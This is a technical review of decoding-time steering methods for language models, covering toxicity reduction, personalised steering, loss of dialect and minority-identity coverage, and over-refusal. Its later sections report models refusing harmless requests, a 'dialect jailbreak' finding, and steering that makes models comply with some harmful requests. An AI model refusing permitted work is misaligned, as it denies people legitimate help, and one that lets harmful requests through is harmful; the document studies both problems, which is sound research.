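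The token weights ignore context, so a word counts the same in an insult as in a news report. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a neural classifier predicts toxicity better than their weights. They also exaggerate the toxicity scores before fitting the weights, so the method does not strictly condition on Perspective's probabilities. The good results suggest that even a crude classifier can work well if the decoder takes future words into account. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a similar lookahead for GPT-2 and for image captions.

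### Steering only when the context calls for it

A simpler option is to steer only when toxicity is detected. Several teams have tried this with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations instead of its predictions. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) compares constant steering with versions that switch on for particular inputs or particular tokens. On Gemma, both conditional versions reduced toxicity nearly as much as constant steering. On GPT-2, average toxicity was 0.05 to 0.12 higher when steering switched token by token than when it switched for a whole input. As the strength increased, the conditional versions kept more of the output at least partly fluent than constant steering did.

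*DAPI* (2025) rescales the strength at every token, because once the text is under control, more steering helps little and can harm fluency. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds variable strength to existing steering methods and reports a consistently better trade-off between toxicity and usefulness. Variable strength therefore looks promising for text, but these results don't show how much it would help a method that subtracts one prediction from another.

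### Different thresholds for different users

The right strength may also depend on the reader, since people disagree about what is offensive. Two June 2026 bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tried to adapt Llama 3.1 8B to individual users. They used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100.

Both students inferred what offended each user from an average of the Perspective scores of the answers the user had rated, with disliked answers counting more. The scores covered six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. To test a method, they measured the average difference between the Perspective scores of the steered answer and those of the answer the user had accepted in PRISM. This difference is called the error below, and a lower error means a closer match to the user's apparent tolerance.

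*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026) used the DExperts formula with prompts in place of trained experts. The user's profile determined which kind of toxicity the two prompts described, such as insults or threats, but the strength α was the same for everyone. Each run used 240 prompts.

| Method | Change in error, α = 0.25 | Change in error, α = 2.2 | MMLU accuracy, α = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt only | +15.3% | −9.6% | 68.5% |
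| Positive and negative prompts | +8.7% | −12.7% | 70.2% |

Without steering, MMLU accuracy was 70.6%. The positive prompt seems to protect general knowledge, much as the non-toxic expert protected fluency in DExperts. Weak steering made the match worse. Trache suggests that the signal was too weak to overcome the model's usual choices, which could explain a lack of improvement but not a rise of 15%. Results varied a lot between runs, so chance may have contributed.

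Coroi (2026), in *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, varied when and how strongly to steer. At each step, the open classifier Detoxify scores the 20 most likely next tokens, and the decoder lowers the log probabilities of the toxic ones. The thesis tests four versions:

- Always on: the penalty is a fixed strength times the token's toxicity scores, weighted by the user's profile.
- Off for tolerant users: users who seem comfortable with toxic answers get no steering.
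- Above the user's threshold: the penalty applies only when a score exceeds the median score of the answers that the user had accepted, and it grows with the size of the excess.
- Learned: a classifier predicts the best strength for each user and prompt.

The table covers the three fixed rules, each tested on three samples of 200 prompts.

| Version | Prompts affected | Fall in error, all prompts | Fall in error, affected prompts | Answers with a higher error |
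|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 78% | 21.0% | 23.1% | 31.2% |
| Off for tolerant users | 70% | 19.2% | 25.8% | 29.3% |
| Above the user's threshold | 13% | 14.8% | 34.1% | 11.2% |

The threshold version achieved about 70% of the always-on version's improvement while apparently affecting far fewer prompts, as the theory would predict. Its 34.1% figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only 78 prompts, which had more than twice the initial error of the prompts the always-on version affected. The figure ranged from 9% to 48% across the three samples.

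The count of 78 changed answers is also doubtful. If 11.2% of the 600 answers had a higher error, then 67 got worse. That would be most of the 78, yet Coroi writes that this version rarely makes an answer worse. The significance test in the thesis also gives a rank sum of 6,995, but 78 changed answers could produce at most 3,081. The method therefore probably changed more than 78 answers.

The average errors were all small. Always-on steering lowered the average from 0.0107 to 0.0085 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a few answers can account for much of that reduction. In one example, the model blanked out part of a swearword in a quotation, which reduced that answer's error from 0.308 to 0.005. A change of that size in one answer lowers the average of a 200-prompt sample by 0.0015.

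The learned version produced worse answers than no steering. Its classifier fitted its 991 training examples perfectly but was right only 51% to 63% of the time for new users. Coroi blames the data, since PRISM's users mainly judged helpfulness, and accepted and rejected answers typically differed in toxicity by only about 0.01.

The profiles are also ambiguous. In the always-on version, a high score for a category means that the user dislikes it, so the penalty increases, but the version for tolerant users treats a high average score as a sign of tolerance and turns steering off. Coroi acknowledges that the scores partly reflect how much toxic text a user happened to see.

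There was still a small sign of real personalisation. Among 137 users whose unsteered answers were somewhat toxic, the pattern of reductions across categories matched the user's own profile better than a random one (median similarity 0.845 against 0.765).

In *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026), the two students and their colleagues then compared seven methods on 600 prompt-and-user records. Trache's method with both prompts reduced the error by 28.9%, more than twice the reduction reported in the thesis. A single tuning run at the same α reduced it by only 2.1%, which shows how unstable these measurements are. The method was also hardly better than chance at targeting each user's most sensitive categories, so most of the gain came from making answers milder for everyone.

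Putting safety instructions and examples chosen for the user before the prompt reduced the error the most, by 47.4%, but it did little to target individual sensitivities and had the lowest MMLU accuracy of the seven methods. Always-on classifier guidance reduced the error by 33.6% and targeted those sensitivities better. Diaconescu and colleagues didn't include the threshold version in the comparison.

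## Loss of dialect and of mentions of minority groups

Steering makes a model avoid every word that is more common in toxic text, including words harmless in themselves. Abusive comments often target gay people and Muslims, so the words "gay" and "Muslim" are common in them. People and classifiers also tend to mistake African American English for rude language. A steered model can therefore lose coverage, meaning it gets worse at predicting and writing harmless text about some groups or in some dialects.

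Millions of people in the United States speak African American English. As *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) points out, not all of them are African American, and not all African Americans speak it. Researchers usually compare it with White-aligned English, their name for the English typical of white Americans.

### Perplexity on harmless tweets

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured the loss for DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and filtering of finished texts. They applied all four to a medium-sized GPT-2 and used comments from Jigsaw's competition as training data. They then measured perplexity on tweets that people had written:

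- toxic tweets in White-aligned English
- harmless tweets in White-aligned English
- equivalents of those harmless tweets in African American English
- 1,000 harmless tweets containing at least one of 26 identity words, such as "gay", "Muslim", "Mexican" or "transgender"

Steering raised perplexity a lot on the toxic tweets, as intended, but also raised it on the three harmless sets, where it would ideally have stayed the same. The rise was much larger for African American English and identity words than for White-aligned English. Under PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets with identity words, so a typical token kept about 48% of its former probability in the first set and 23% in the second.

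These identity tweets were probably milder than average, because Xu and colleagues removed the tweets that Perspective rated as toxic, and Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of text that contains identity words.

The gap between the dialects widened as steering got stronger. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on tweets in White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. The two sets of tweets have the same content, so a difference in topic can't explain the gap.

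The ratio of 400 is good evidence that steering penalises the dialect more, but little evidence of what a reader would notice. It doesn't mean that the model's own writing is 400 times worse, since the model can use words other than the penalised ones. GeDi is also an extreme case. Its default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength for the main comparison.

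### What readers noticed

Xu and colleagues cut tweets in half to make 50 prompts in each dialect, then had the models continue each prompt for 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each steered continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2 and judged which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more relevant to the topic and which was closer in style.

All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually lowered quality somewhat. More than 80% of the raters found GeDi's continuations less relevant than GPT-2's, and only DAPT avoided a loss of fluency. Every measure of quality was lower for prompts in African American English. The largest drop was in relevance, where raters preferred GeDi only half as often on these prompts as on the White-aligned ones.

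One pair of prompts describes someone confronting a man who is disrespecting a woman. After the White-aligned version, GeDi continued with "so I said that she shouldn't wear", which is unfinished but makes sense. After the other version, it wrote "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

The sample is small. Each comparison used a randomly chosen method, so if each prompt appeared with only one method, each method was tested on only about a dozen prompts per dialect. The raters also came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and Xu and colleagues argue that crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with African American English. Such raters may judge fluency and style in the dialect poorly, though they can probably still tell when a continuation changes the subject. The ratings agree with the perplexity results, which makes the overall finding credible, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

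If steering does make a model worse at a dialect, speakers of that dialect would have to switch to standard English to get useful text from it. Avoiding a group's name can also prevent a model from discussing a whole subject. Xu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Zo chatbot, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### How the labels cause it

All four methods learn from comments that people have labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Xu and colleagues describe two ways in which harmless language becomes associated with the toxic label. Annotators misread African American English as rude, and many toxic comments attack minorities, which makes the names of these groups more common in toxic comments than in others. Labelling every comment correctly would fix the first problem but not the second, because "Muslim" would still be more common in the toxic comments.

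DExperts was trained on the same data, which Surana and colleagues identify as Jigsaw's Unintended Bias dataset. Xu and colleagues didn't test DExperts, but its formula shows how the problem could arise. The table uses invented probabilities and α = 2.

| Word | Expert | Anti-expert | Factor before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| honestly | 4% | 4% | 1 |
| ain't | 1% | 2% | 1/4 |
| gay | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1/9 |

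The non-toxic expert still protects "honestly", but it can't protect "gay" or "ain't", which are more common in the toxic set. The penalties also multiply over a text, so a text written in dialect throughout is penalized more than a text with one dialect word. Three forms with the same ratio as "ain't" would make a sentence 64 times less likely before rescaling.

A simpler explanation for part of the rise in perplexity could be that the methods were trained on website comments, and a model steered by them may handle any unfamiliar text badly, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing tweets in the dialect with other tweets controls for the change of medium, but the dialect may still be rarer in the comments.

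*Not Safe for All* (2026) separates the two explanations for the safety filters of image generators. It compares prompts rewritten in a dialect with prompts containing random typos that change the text by about the same amount. The typos hardly affected the filters' accuracy, while dialect grammar shifted it substantially. Indian English, however, had almost no effect beyond that of typos (−1.56 percentage points in one test). So the filters don't react to all unusual text, or even to all dialects. This fits the idea that they have linked particular dialects to harm, although these filters only classify prompts and don't steer a language model.

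Toxicity classifiers still have the same bias. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested such tools on YouTube and Twitter posts and two sets of spoken interviews, and found that most of the tools were biased against African American English. Using one to guide or evaluate a newer decoding method would therefore bring the problem back.

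### Models trained on filtered text

Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss when they removed toxic documents before training. They trained one version of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on all of C4, a large collection of web pages, and three others on what remained after removing documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents.

They report loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, on three kinds of harmless or everyday text:

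- Gender: 3,204 Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors. Before filtering, the loss was almost identical, 3.412 for men and 3.414 for women. Filtering raised it more for women.
- Ethnicity: 7,657 Wikipedia sentences about Americans of European, African, Asian and Hispanic background. Loss rose more for the minority groups than for European Americans, and most for Hispanic Americans.
- Dialect: 10,000 tweets from two sets, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English. Loss before filtering was already 5.53 for the first and 4.77 for the second, and filtering widened the gap.

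The dialect figures correspond to perplexities of about 252 and 118. African American English makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4, which probably explains much of this initial difference. But rarity or difficulty can't explain the whole pattern, because filtering worsened predictions most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the model had initially predicted better than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68).

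Filtering also weakened the model in general. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 7% on the least toxic web documents and by 34% on the most toxic. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as a smaller, unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

This evidence concerns the training text, so it doesn't transfer directly to decoding. A model trained on few documents about a group learns less about that group, and no decoding setting can restore the missing knowledge. Steering leaves the knowledge in the model and suppresses its use, so a developer can turn the steering down. DAPT lies between the two because it changes the model through further training. Of the methods in Xu and colleagues' perplexity test, only PPLM and GeDi steer at decoding time.

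Training-time filtering could also interfere with steering. A toxicity classifier built on the filtered model's internal representations was somewhat less accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.73 instead of 0.78. Welbl and colleagues suggest that this could harm self-debiasing, which depends on the model recognising unwanted text.

### Human raters and flagged texts

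Automatic toxicity scores differ more between the dialects than human ratings do. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in both dialects as prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. They also had people rate 100 continuations for each model and dialect, on a scale where 1 means everyone found the text toxic.

| Measure and model | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
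| Toxicity probability, unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability, strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating, unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating, strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Only the Perspective figures show a clear gap between the dialects. The human ratings have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so the differences between dialects in these ratings could easily be due to chance. Perspective also scored 27.9% of the original tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. The gap in the toxicity probabilities may therefore come mostly from the classifier.

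The results for identity words are less clear. With the strictest filter, the share of Perspective-flagged texts that contained "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2%. Before filtering, the word appeared in only 0.7% of all the model's texts. The share of flagged texts that contained "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

Filtering removed many of the insults that had made up most of the flagged texts, so false alarms made up a larger share of the rest. The increases therefore don't mean that the model wrote about gay people or Muslims more often. One false alarm, which scores 0.52, describes the proud parent of "a beautiful gay son". One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts of this kind and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

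A developer who raises the strength until Perspective flags nothing would therefore suppress many harmless mentions of minority groups along with the remaining abuse. The toxicity score would keep improving without showing this loss.

### A small rise in loss can hide a large bias

Loss can also fail to reveal the problem. Welbl and colleagues show this for a filter that generates whole texts and rejects those it considers toxic. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by no more than:

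−ln(ε) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the text. Suppose a biased filter accepts texts about actresses only once in 100 million attempts. Readers would almost never see such a text, but for a text of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.18 and perplexity by at most 20%. A table of perplexities would therefore show only modest damage.

Welbl and colleagues calculated upper limits on the increase in loss for a filter that keeps the least toxic of four texts. The limits were between 0.09 and 0.13 for every gender and ethnic group they tested. Even a strongly biased filter could produce similar figures, because rejection lowers a text's probability only once, and the calculation spreads this reduction over all its tokens.

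Xu and colleagues left filtering out of their perplexity results because it doesn't change the model's word-by-word predictions, so their only evidence about filtering comes from crowdworkers. Large perplexity gaps, such as those for PPLM and GeDi, do show bias, but a method with a small gap may still be biased, and the only way to check is to read what the model writes about each group.

DExperts' truncation also makes perplexity infinite for any tweet that contains a removed token. An experimenter would have to turn truncation off, which would change the method, or rely on human readers instead of perplexity.

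### A gender test of DExperts and self-debiasing

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, compared DExperts and self-debiasing directly. They took 175 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that contained a gendered word and made a second version of each by swapping that word, for example "wife" for "husband". They measured how much GPT-2 Large's continuations differed between the two versions. Their own method, UDDIA, adjusts a small number of the model's parameters during generation.

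| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Perplexity gap | Toxicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 71.4% | 24.57 | 5.50 | 20.6 |
| DAPT | 52.6% | 32.57 | 6.35 | 25.1 |
| PPLM | 70.9% | 34.95 | 10.46 | 27.4 |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 30.82 | 6.26 | 20.0 |
| Self-debiasing | 60.0% | 28.14 | 4.36 | 29.7 |
| UDDIA, full version | 10.0% | 22.72 | 3.10 | 15.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that detoxification widens the perplexity gap between groups, but the evidence for DExperts is weak. Its gap rose by 14% while its overall perplexity rose by 25%, so the gap shrank from 22% to 20% of overall perplexity. Only PPLM widened the gap in both absolute and relative terms. DExperts also greatly reduced toxicity while leaving the toxicity gap almost unchanged.

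This doesn't show that DExperts avoids the problem that Xu and colleagues found. "Gay" and dialect spellings are rarer than words such as "wife" and "husband", and they are more strongly linked to the toxic label. Perplexity was also measured on the model's own text, which can be fluent even if the model has avoided a subject. GeDi is a closer comparison because it also contrasts toxic with non-toxic comments. Its results make a loss of coverage likely for DExperts too, but they don't show how large the loss would be.

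### Whether a written description avoids the problem

Self-debiasing uses no labelled comments, so an annotator's mistake can't enter it directly. Xu and colleagues nevertheless predict that steering with prompts would probably show the same kind of bias. They cite three papers whose methods search automatically for effective prompts, and a search that relies on a biased classifier would inherit its errors. Self-debiasing uses a plain description of the unwanted text instead, so the prediction needs a different justification there.

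One possible explanation is that the model learned from the same internet. If insults on the web often name minorities, a model steered towards insults will make those names more likely, and subtraction will then penalise them. The effect could be especially strong in the original form of self-debiasing, because one of the six descriptions that Schick and colleagues used asks for identity attacks. A prompt announcing hostile comments about someone's identity would probably raise the probability of identity words. If it raised the probability of "gay" from 1% to 4% in a harmless sentence, the word would keep only 5% of its original probability at λ = 100, before rescaling.

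However, self-debiasing might give a dialect some protection, because its formula barely penalises rare words and many dialect spellings are probably rare enough to benefit. The same weakness lets rare slurs through. Classifier-free guidance would penalise the dialect spellings in full.

Yang and colleagues' self-debiasing results are only indirect evidence about suppressing toxicity, because the negative prompt was about social bias. In the gender test, the perplexity gap shrank and the toxicity gap grew. Yang and colleagues also tested a smaller GPT-2 on prompts about Black, white and Asian people. On simple template sentences, the toxicity gap between the groups fell from 13.7 to 9.0, but the sentiment gap rose from 10.2 to 17.3. On more varied prompts, both gaps fell.

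In both sets, the model's next-word predictions for the three groups became much less alike. On a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 100 (no overlap), the distance rose from 11.3 to 36.1 for the templates and from 14.1 to 30.2 for the varied prompts. A written description can thus make the model depend more on which group a sentence mentions, even when the tone of its text becomes more equal across groups. Quality also fell, with perplexity on the templates rising from 11.5 to 21.7. Meade and colleagues had found that self-debiasing did very little damage to GPT-2, so some of this loss may come from the implementation.

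The paired tweets that Xu and colleagues used would allow a better test of self-debiasing, whose perplexity stays finite. A negative prompt of random letters could serve as the baseline.

### Dialect and identity in chat models

Chat models usually learn to avoid abusive language during training, through filtered data and human feedback. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that this may worsen dialect bias, since filters disproportionately remove text by or about minorities. Welbl and colleagues measured this mechanism, but the argument alone doesn't show how strong it is in current products.

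*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that current models refused more often when users said that they were Black, and that the models' answers moved further from a reference text. When users wrote in a dialect instead, the answers were less sanitised, which the paper calls a "dialect jailbreak". In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, detoxification had made models worse at handling both identity words and dialect. The newer result suggests that safety-trained models now respond mainly to explicit keywords, so testing with identity words can't replace testing with dialect, or the reverse.

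The simplest remedy for a developer who steers a model at decoding time is to steer it less strongly, because Xu and colleagues found that the bias grew with steering strength for every technique. Better labels would also help, but they cost more, and methods for training a fair model on biased labels were still far from perfect in 2021. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) applies one such method by training the language model with a toxicity score designed to be less biased against identity words. It reports better automatic scores than existing approaches.

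With DExperts, a developer could also change the experts' training text. If harmless comments in African American English and harmless mentions of minorities were as common in the expert's data as toxic ones are in the anti-expert's, the two models' predictions would largely cancel for those words, as they already do for the general style of web comments. People who know the dialect would have to supply the comments, or the same labelling errors would return.

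## Refusals of harmless requests

Steering a chat model away from harmful answers can also make it refuse innocent questions. Someone who asks "How can I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a computer program, but Llama 2 has refused to explain how. The model seems to react to the word "kill", which also appears in questions like "How can I kill a person?" Like the loss of dialect and identity words, this error, called over-refusal, affects harmless language because of its association with harmful language.

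In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B refuse harmless questions. They had the models classify questions as safe or unsafe and measured how much the alarming word in each question influenced the result. The word had about as much influence in safe questions as in unsafe ones, and more when the system prompt stressed safety. A safety prompt also made stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" more predictable after harmless questions. For Llama 2 7B, their perplexity fell from 83.0 to 21.9, so a typical token in them became almost four times as likely.

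### Tests for over-refusal

The best-known test is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, which a model should answer, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, which most models should refuse. Both sets are necessary because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the unsafe prompts.

A judge, usually another language model, sorts the answers into three classes. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, even a wrong one. Full refusal includes answers that only suggest something else, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. A partial refusal combines refusal and compliance, for example by warning that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then listing ways to do it. Shi and colleagues counted full and partial refusals together and used GPT-4 as the judge. The refusal rates GPT-4 found for three models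 were close to those found by three human raters.

The researchers also built their own test, OKTest, with 300 harmless questions and no harmful ones. GPT-4 wrote questions containing words from a list of more than a thousand sensitive ones, and the researchers checked the questions by hand.

OR-Bench, from 2024, is larger and much harder than XSTest. Qi and colleagues' percentages for it correspond to 1,319 harmless prompts. Without steering, Llama 3 8B refused 67.2% of them, compared with 5.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Qi and colleagues took their harmful requests from XSTest's unsafe half, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so most of these requests have no harmless counterpart in the test. They used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to classify the answers.

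### How subtraction turns "Sure" into "Sorry"

ROSE lowers the scores of words that begin a compliant answer, even when the request is harmless, because its harmful reverse prompt makes those words more likely.

The first word of an answer shows the effect. Let d be the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry", so that a positive d favours compliance. After the subtraction, the difference is:

d with the safe prompt − α · d with the reverse prompt

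The table uses invented numbers and α = 0.5. The last row repeats the earlier example of a harmful request.

| Request | d, safe prompt | d, reverse prompt | d after subtraction | First word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I boil an egg? | 8 | 9 | 3.5 | Sure |
| How can I kill a Python process? | 2 | 6 | −1 | Sorry |
| Write a threatening letter | 1 | 5 | −1.5 | Sorry |

The model would have answered the Python question under either prompt, but the subtraction makes it refuse. With α = 0.5, "Sure" wins only if the preference for it under the safe prompt is more than half as strong as it is under the reverse prompt. An innocent request passes easily because both prompts lead to nearly the same prediction. A question with an alarming word may be refused because the safe prompt weakens the preference for "Sure" and the reverse prompt doesn't. The letter has the same pattern of scores, and the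 formula uses only these scores to distinguish the two requests.

A real model can also begin a helpful answer in many ways. Zhao and colleagues published two examples of replies to harmless requests under adversarial contrastive decoding, the version of this method with trained prompts. When asked for help with handwriting, one model began with "Sure!" under ordinary decoding and "Yes, I can certainly help you with that!" under steering. Another switched from "Sure, I can help!" to "Of course!". The subtraction may have pushed "Sure" down far enough for another friendly opening to overtake it, which would do no harm. The model refuses only when an opening like "Sorry" is the strongest remaining candidate.

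### What the safety methods do to harmless requests

ROSE's published results don't show how often it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Zhong and colleagues list all 450 XSTest prompts among their test data, but they report results only for the 200 unsafe ones, in both the main text and the appendix. A method that made the model refuse more requests of every kind could have produced the same gain of about 11 points on those unsafe prompts.

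Adversarial contrastive decoding trains its prompts to discourage needless refusals, but neither version of the paper includes an over-refusal test. One harmless example in the paper is a question about why chameleons change colour, which does not resemble a dangerous request. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between safety and performance may be worse in "edge cases or specific tasks".

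The closest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared a model's predictions with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and added the difference at the start of every answer. The average refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 32.6% to 56.6% for Llama 3 8B, from 41.2% to 56.2% for Gemma 2 9B and from 14.8% to 31.3% for Qwen3 8B.

This isn't a test of ROSE. ROSE's reverse prompt instructs the model to comply, and its main prompt doesn't instruct the model to refuse everything, so ROSE could do less damage, but it probably still increases over-refusal somewhat.

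Qi and colleagues also reran SSD, a 2025 decoding method that combines the chat model with a separately trained expert. With Llama 3, SSD raised the average refusal rate on harmless requests from 32.6% to 72.0%, and the model refused 99.3% of the OR-Bench prompts. Qi and colleagues had to train the experts for Gemma and Qwen themselves, and with those models the average rate changed by less than two percentage points.

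### Subtracting the safety prompt

Shi and colleagues used the same kind of contrast to reduce refusals. Their method, self-contrastive decoding or Self-CD, makes one prediction with a system prompt that stresses safety and another with no system prompt. The difference shows which words the safety prompt favours, and the method subtracts it:

softmax(z with safety prompt − α(z with safety prompt − z without))

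At α = 1, the safety prompt cancels out and the model writes as if it had never received one. Larger values push the model further away from refusal. Shi and colleagues chose α = 2.5, which gives:

softmax(2.5 · z without safety prompt − 1.5 · z with safety prompt)

This is classifier-free guidance with γ = 2.5 and the safety prompt as the negative prompt. (Their α corresponds to γ, not to the α of DExperts.)

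Suppose that, after a harmless question, the logit of "Sorry" is 2 higher than that of "Sure" with the safety prompt and 0.5 higher without it. The model would refuse in both cases. Self-CD changes this difference to 2.5 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 2 = −1.75, so the logit of "Sure" is 1.75 higher and the model answers.

The table gives refusal rates in percent for five of the eight models that Shi and colleagues tested, and the average for all eight.

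| Model | XSTest safe half, safety prompt | XSTest, no prompt | XSTest, Self-CD | OKTest, safety prompt | OKTest, no prompt | OKTest, Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.4 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 45.7 | 22.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 59.6 | 39.6 | 9.6 | 45.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| InternLM 7B | 44.8 | 39.2 | 2.0 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 3.3 |
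| Average of eight models | 37.2 | 21.1 | 4.8 | 28.2 | 14.4 | 6.6 |

(The averages here come from the rows for the individual models, because the paper gives conflicting ones, such as 31.8% in the text and 37.2% in the table for the first column.)

Deleting the safety prompt accounted for half of the improvement on XSTest and nearly two thirds on OKTest, and it requires no extra computation. For Mistral, this deletion removed almost all the refusals. The subtraction mattered much more for InternLM and the Llama models, which still refused many harmless questions without a safety prompt.

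Shi and colleagues compared six values of α on XSTest's safe prompts and then reported results on the same prompts, so the reported refusal rates are probably somewhat too low. The refusal rate was also fairly sensitive to α. For Llama 2 7B, it was 19.2% at α = 2, 10.0% at 2.5 and 17.2% at 3.

The paper offers only weak evidence for its claim that Self-CD has almost no effect on safety. It compares steered and ordinary answers to harmful requests, neither of which clearly won, and doesn't report refusal rates. Qi and colleagues measured those rates on newer models using JailbreakBench, and found that Self-CD lowered them from 99% to 85% for Llama 3, from 100% to 90% for Gemma 2 and from 99% to 88% for Qwen3. They were promoting a rival method, but they ran Self-CD with its recommended settings, and drops of 10 to 14 points on all three models are hard to dismiss.

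The formula helps explain the loss. Suppose that, after a harmful request, "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 6 with the safety prompt and by 3 without it. Self-CD gives 2.5 × 3 − 1.5 × 6 = −1.5, so the model complies with a request it would otherwise have refused, with or without the prompt. At α = 2.5, this happens whenever the lead without the prompt is less than 60% of the lead with it. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off as typical of methods that reduce over-refusal and propose a training method to avoid it.

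### Choosing the direction for each request

AdaCD, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, can steer in either direction. It gets its contrast from the prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and decides at each of the first few tokens whether to add or subtract it. The decision depends on two conditions:

1. The most likely token under the refusing prompt is also the most likely token in the ordinary prediction.
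2. The highest probability in the ordinary prediction is at least 90% of the highest probability under the refusing prompt.

If both hold, the model was going to refuse confidently anyway, and AdaCD adds the contrast to make the refusal firmer. Otherwise it subtracts the contrast. (The paper writes the first condition as 1/rank ≥ 0.9, but a token ranked second would score only 0.5, so only the top token can pass.)

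In one published example, Qwen3 was asked a harmless question about killing in a video game. Its probabilities for the first token were 60.8% for "I", 20.7% for "As", 16.1% for "It", 0.9% for "Kill" and 0.4% for "Sure". "I" began a refusal. If "I" had a probability of 99% under the refusing prompt, the second condition would require at least 89.1% in the ordinary prediction. The actual 60.8% is lower, so AdaCD would subtract. In the example, the subtraction raised "Kill" to 90.3% and "Sure" to 9.7%.

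As in DExperts, truncation limits which words the method can promote. A nucleus with p = 0.9 would keep only "I", "As" and "It", as would Mu and colleagues' cutoff of one tenth of the highest probability. With either, the subtraction could not promote "Kill" or "Sure". Qi and colleagues set the cutoff at one hundredth, which keeps "Kill" but protects less against nonsense.

The next table averages the refusal rates of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 over three sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones.

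| Method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.5% | 99.48% |
| SSD | 43.0% | 99.90% |
| Refusal contrast always added | 48.0% | 99.85% |
| Self-CD | 21.7% | 93.14% |
| Refusal contrast always subtracted | 14.8% | 97.48% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.55% |

AdaCD reduced over-refusal by about a third without a measurable loss of safety. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 0.13 points according to the abstract, but by less than 0.1 in the detailed results. Either difference is too small to matter in practice. Always subtracting the contrast prevented more wrong refusals than AdaCD did, but reduced safety by two points. AdaCD's switch is therefore useful mainly for preserving refusals of harmful requests.

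AdaCD lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on OR-Bench from 67.2% to 30.9%, but Gemma's only from 78.7% to 62.5%. It treats a confident refusal as a correct one, so it can't help when the model confidently refuses a harmless question. It can also lead the model to answer a harmful request, because a low-confidence refusal meets the conditions for subtraction. This may be why Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.9% to 97.3%.

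Limiting the contrast to the first few tokens saves time and seems to protect the rest of the answer. AdaCD slowed generation by 2% to 5%, whereas Self-CD took about twice as long as ordinary decoding. GPT-4 rated the answers to everyday requests at an average of 4.43 without steering, 4.49 with AdaCD and 3.88 with Self-CD. Self-CD lowered the score for helpfulness alone from 4.75 to 3.63. It made the models answer more questions, but many of the answers were apparently worse.

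### Measuring both errors

A fair test would use pairs of harmless and harmful requests that share the same alarming words, and run every method on both with the same settings. It would record:

- how often the model refuses the harmless requests, with full and partial refusals listed separately
- how often it gives real help with the harmful ones, whether or not it apologises first
- how useful its answers to the harmless requests are
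- both error rates with no system prompt, with the safety prompt alone and with a meaningless prompt in the contrast
- both error rates at several strengths, with the final strength chosen on separate prompts

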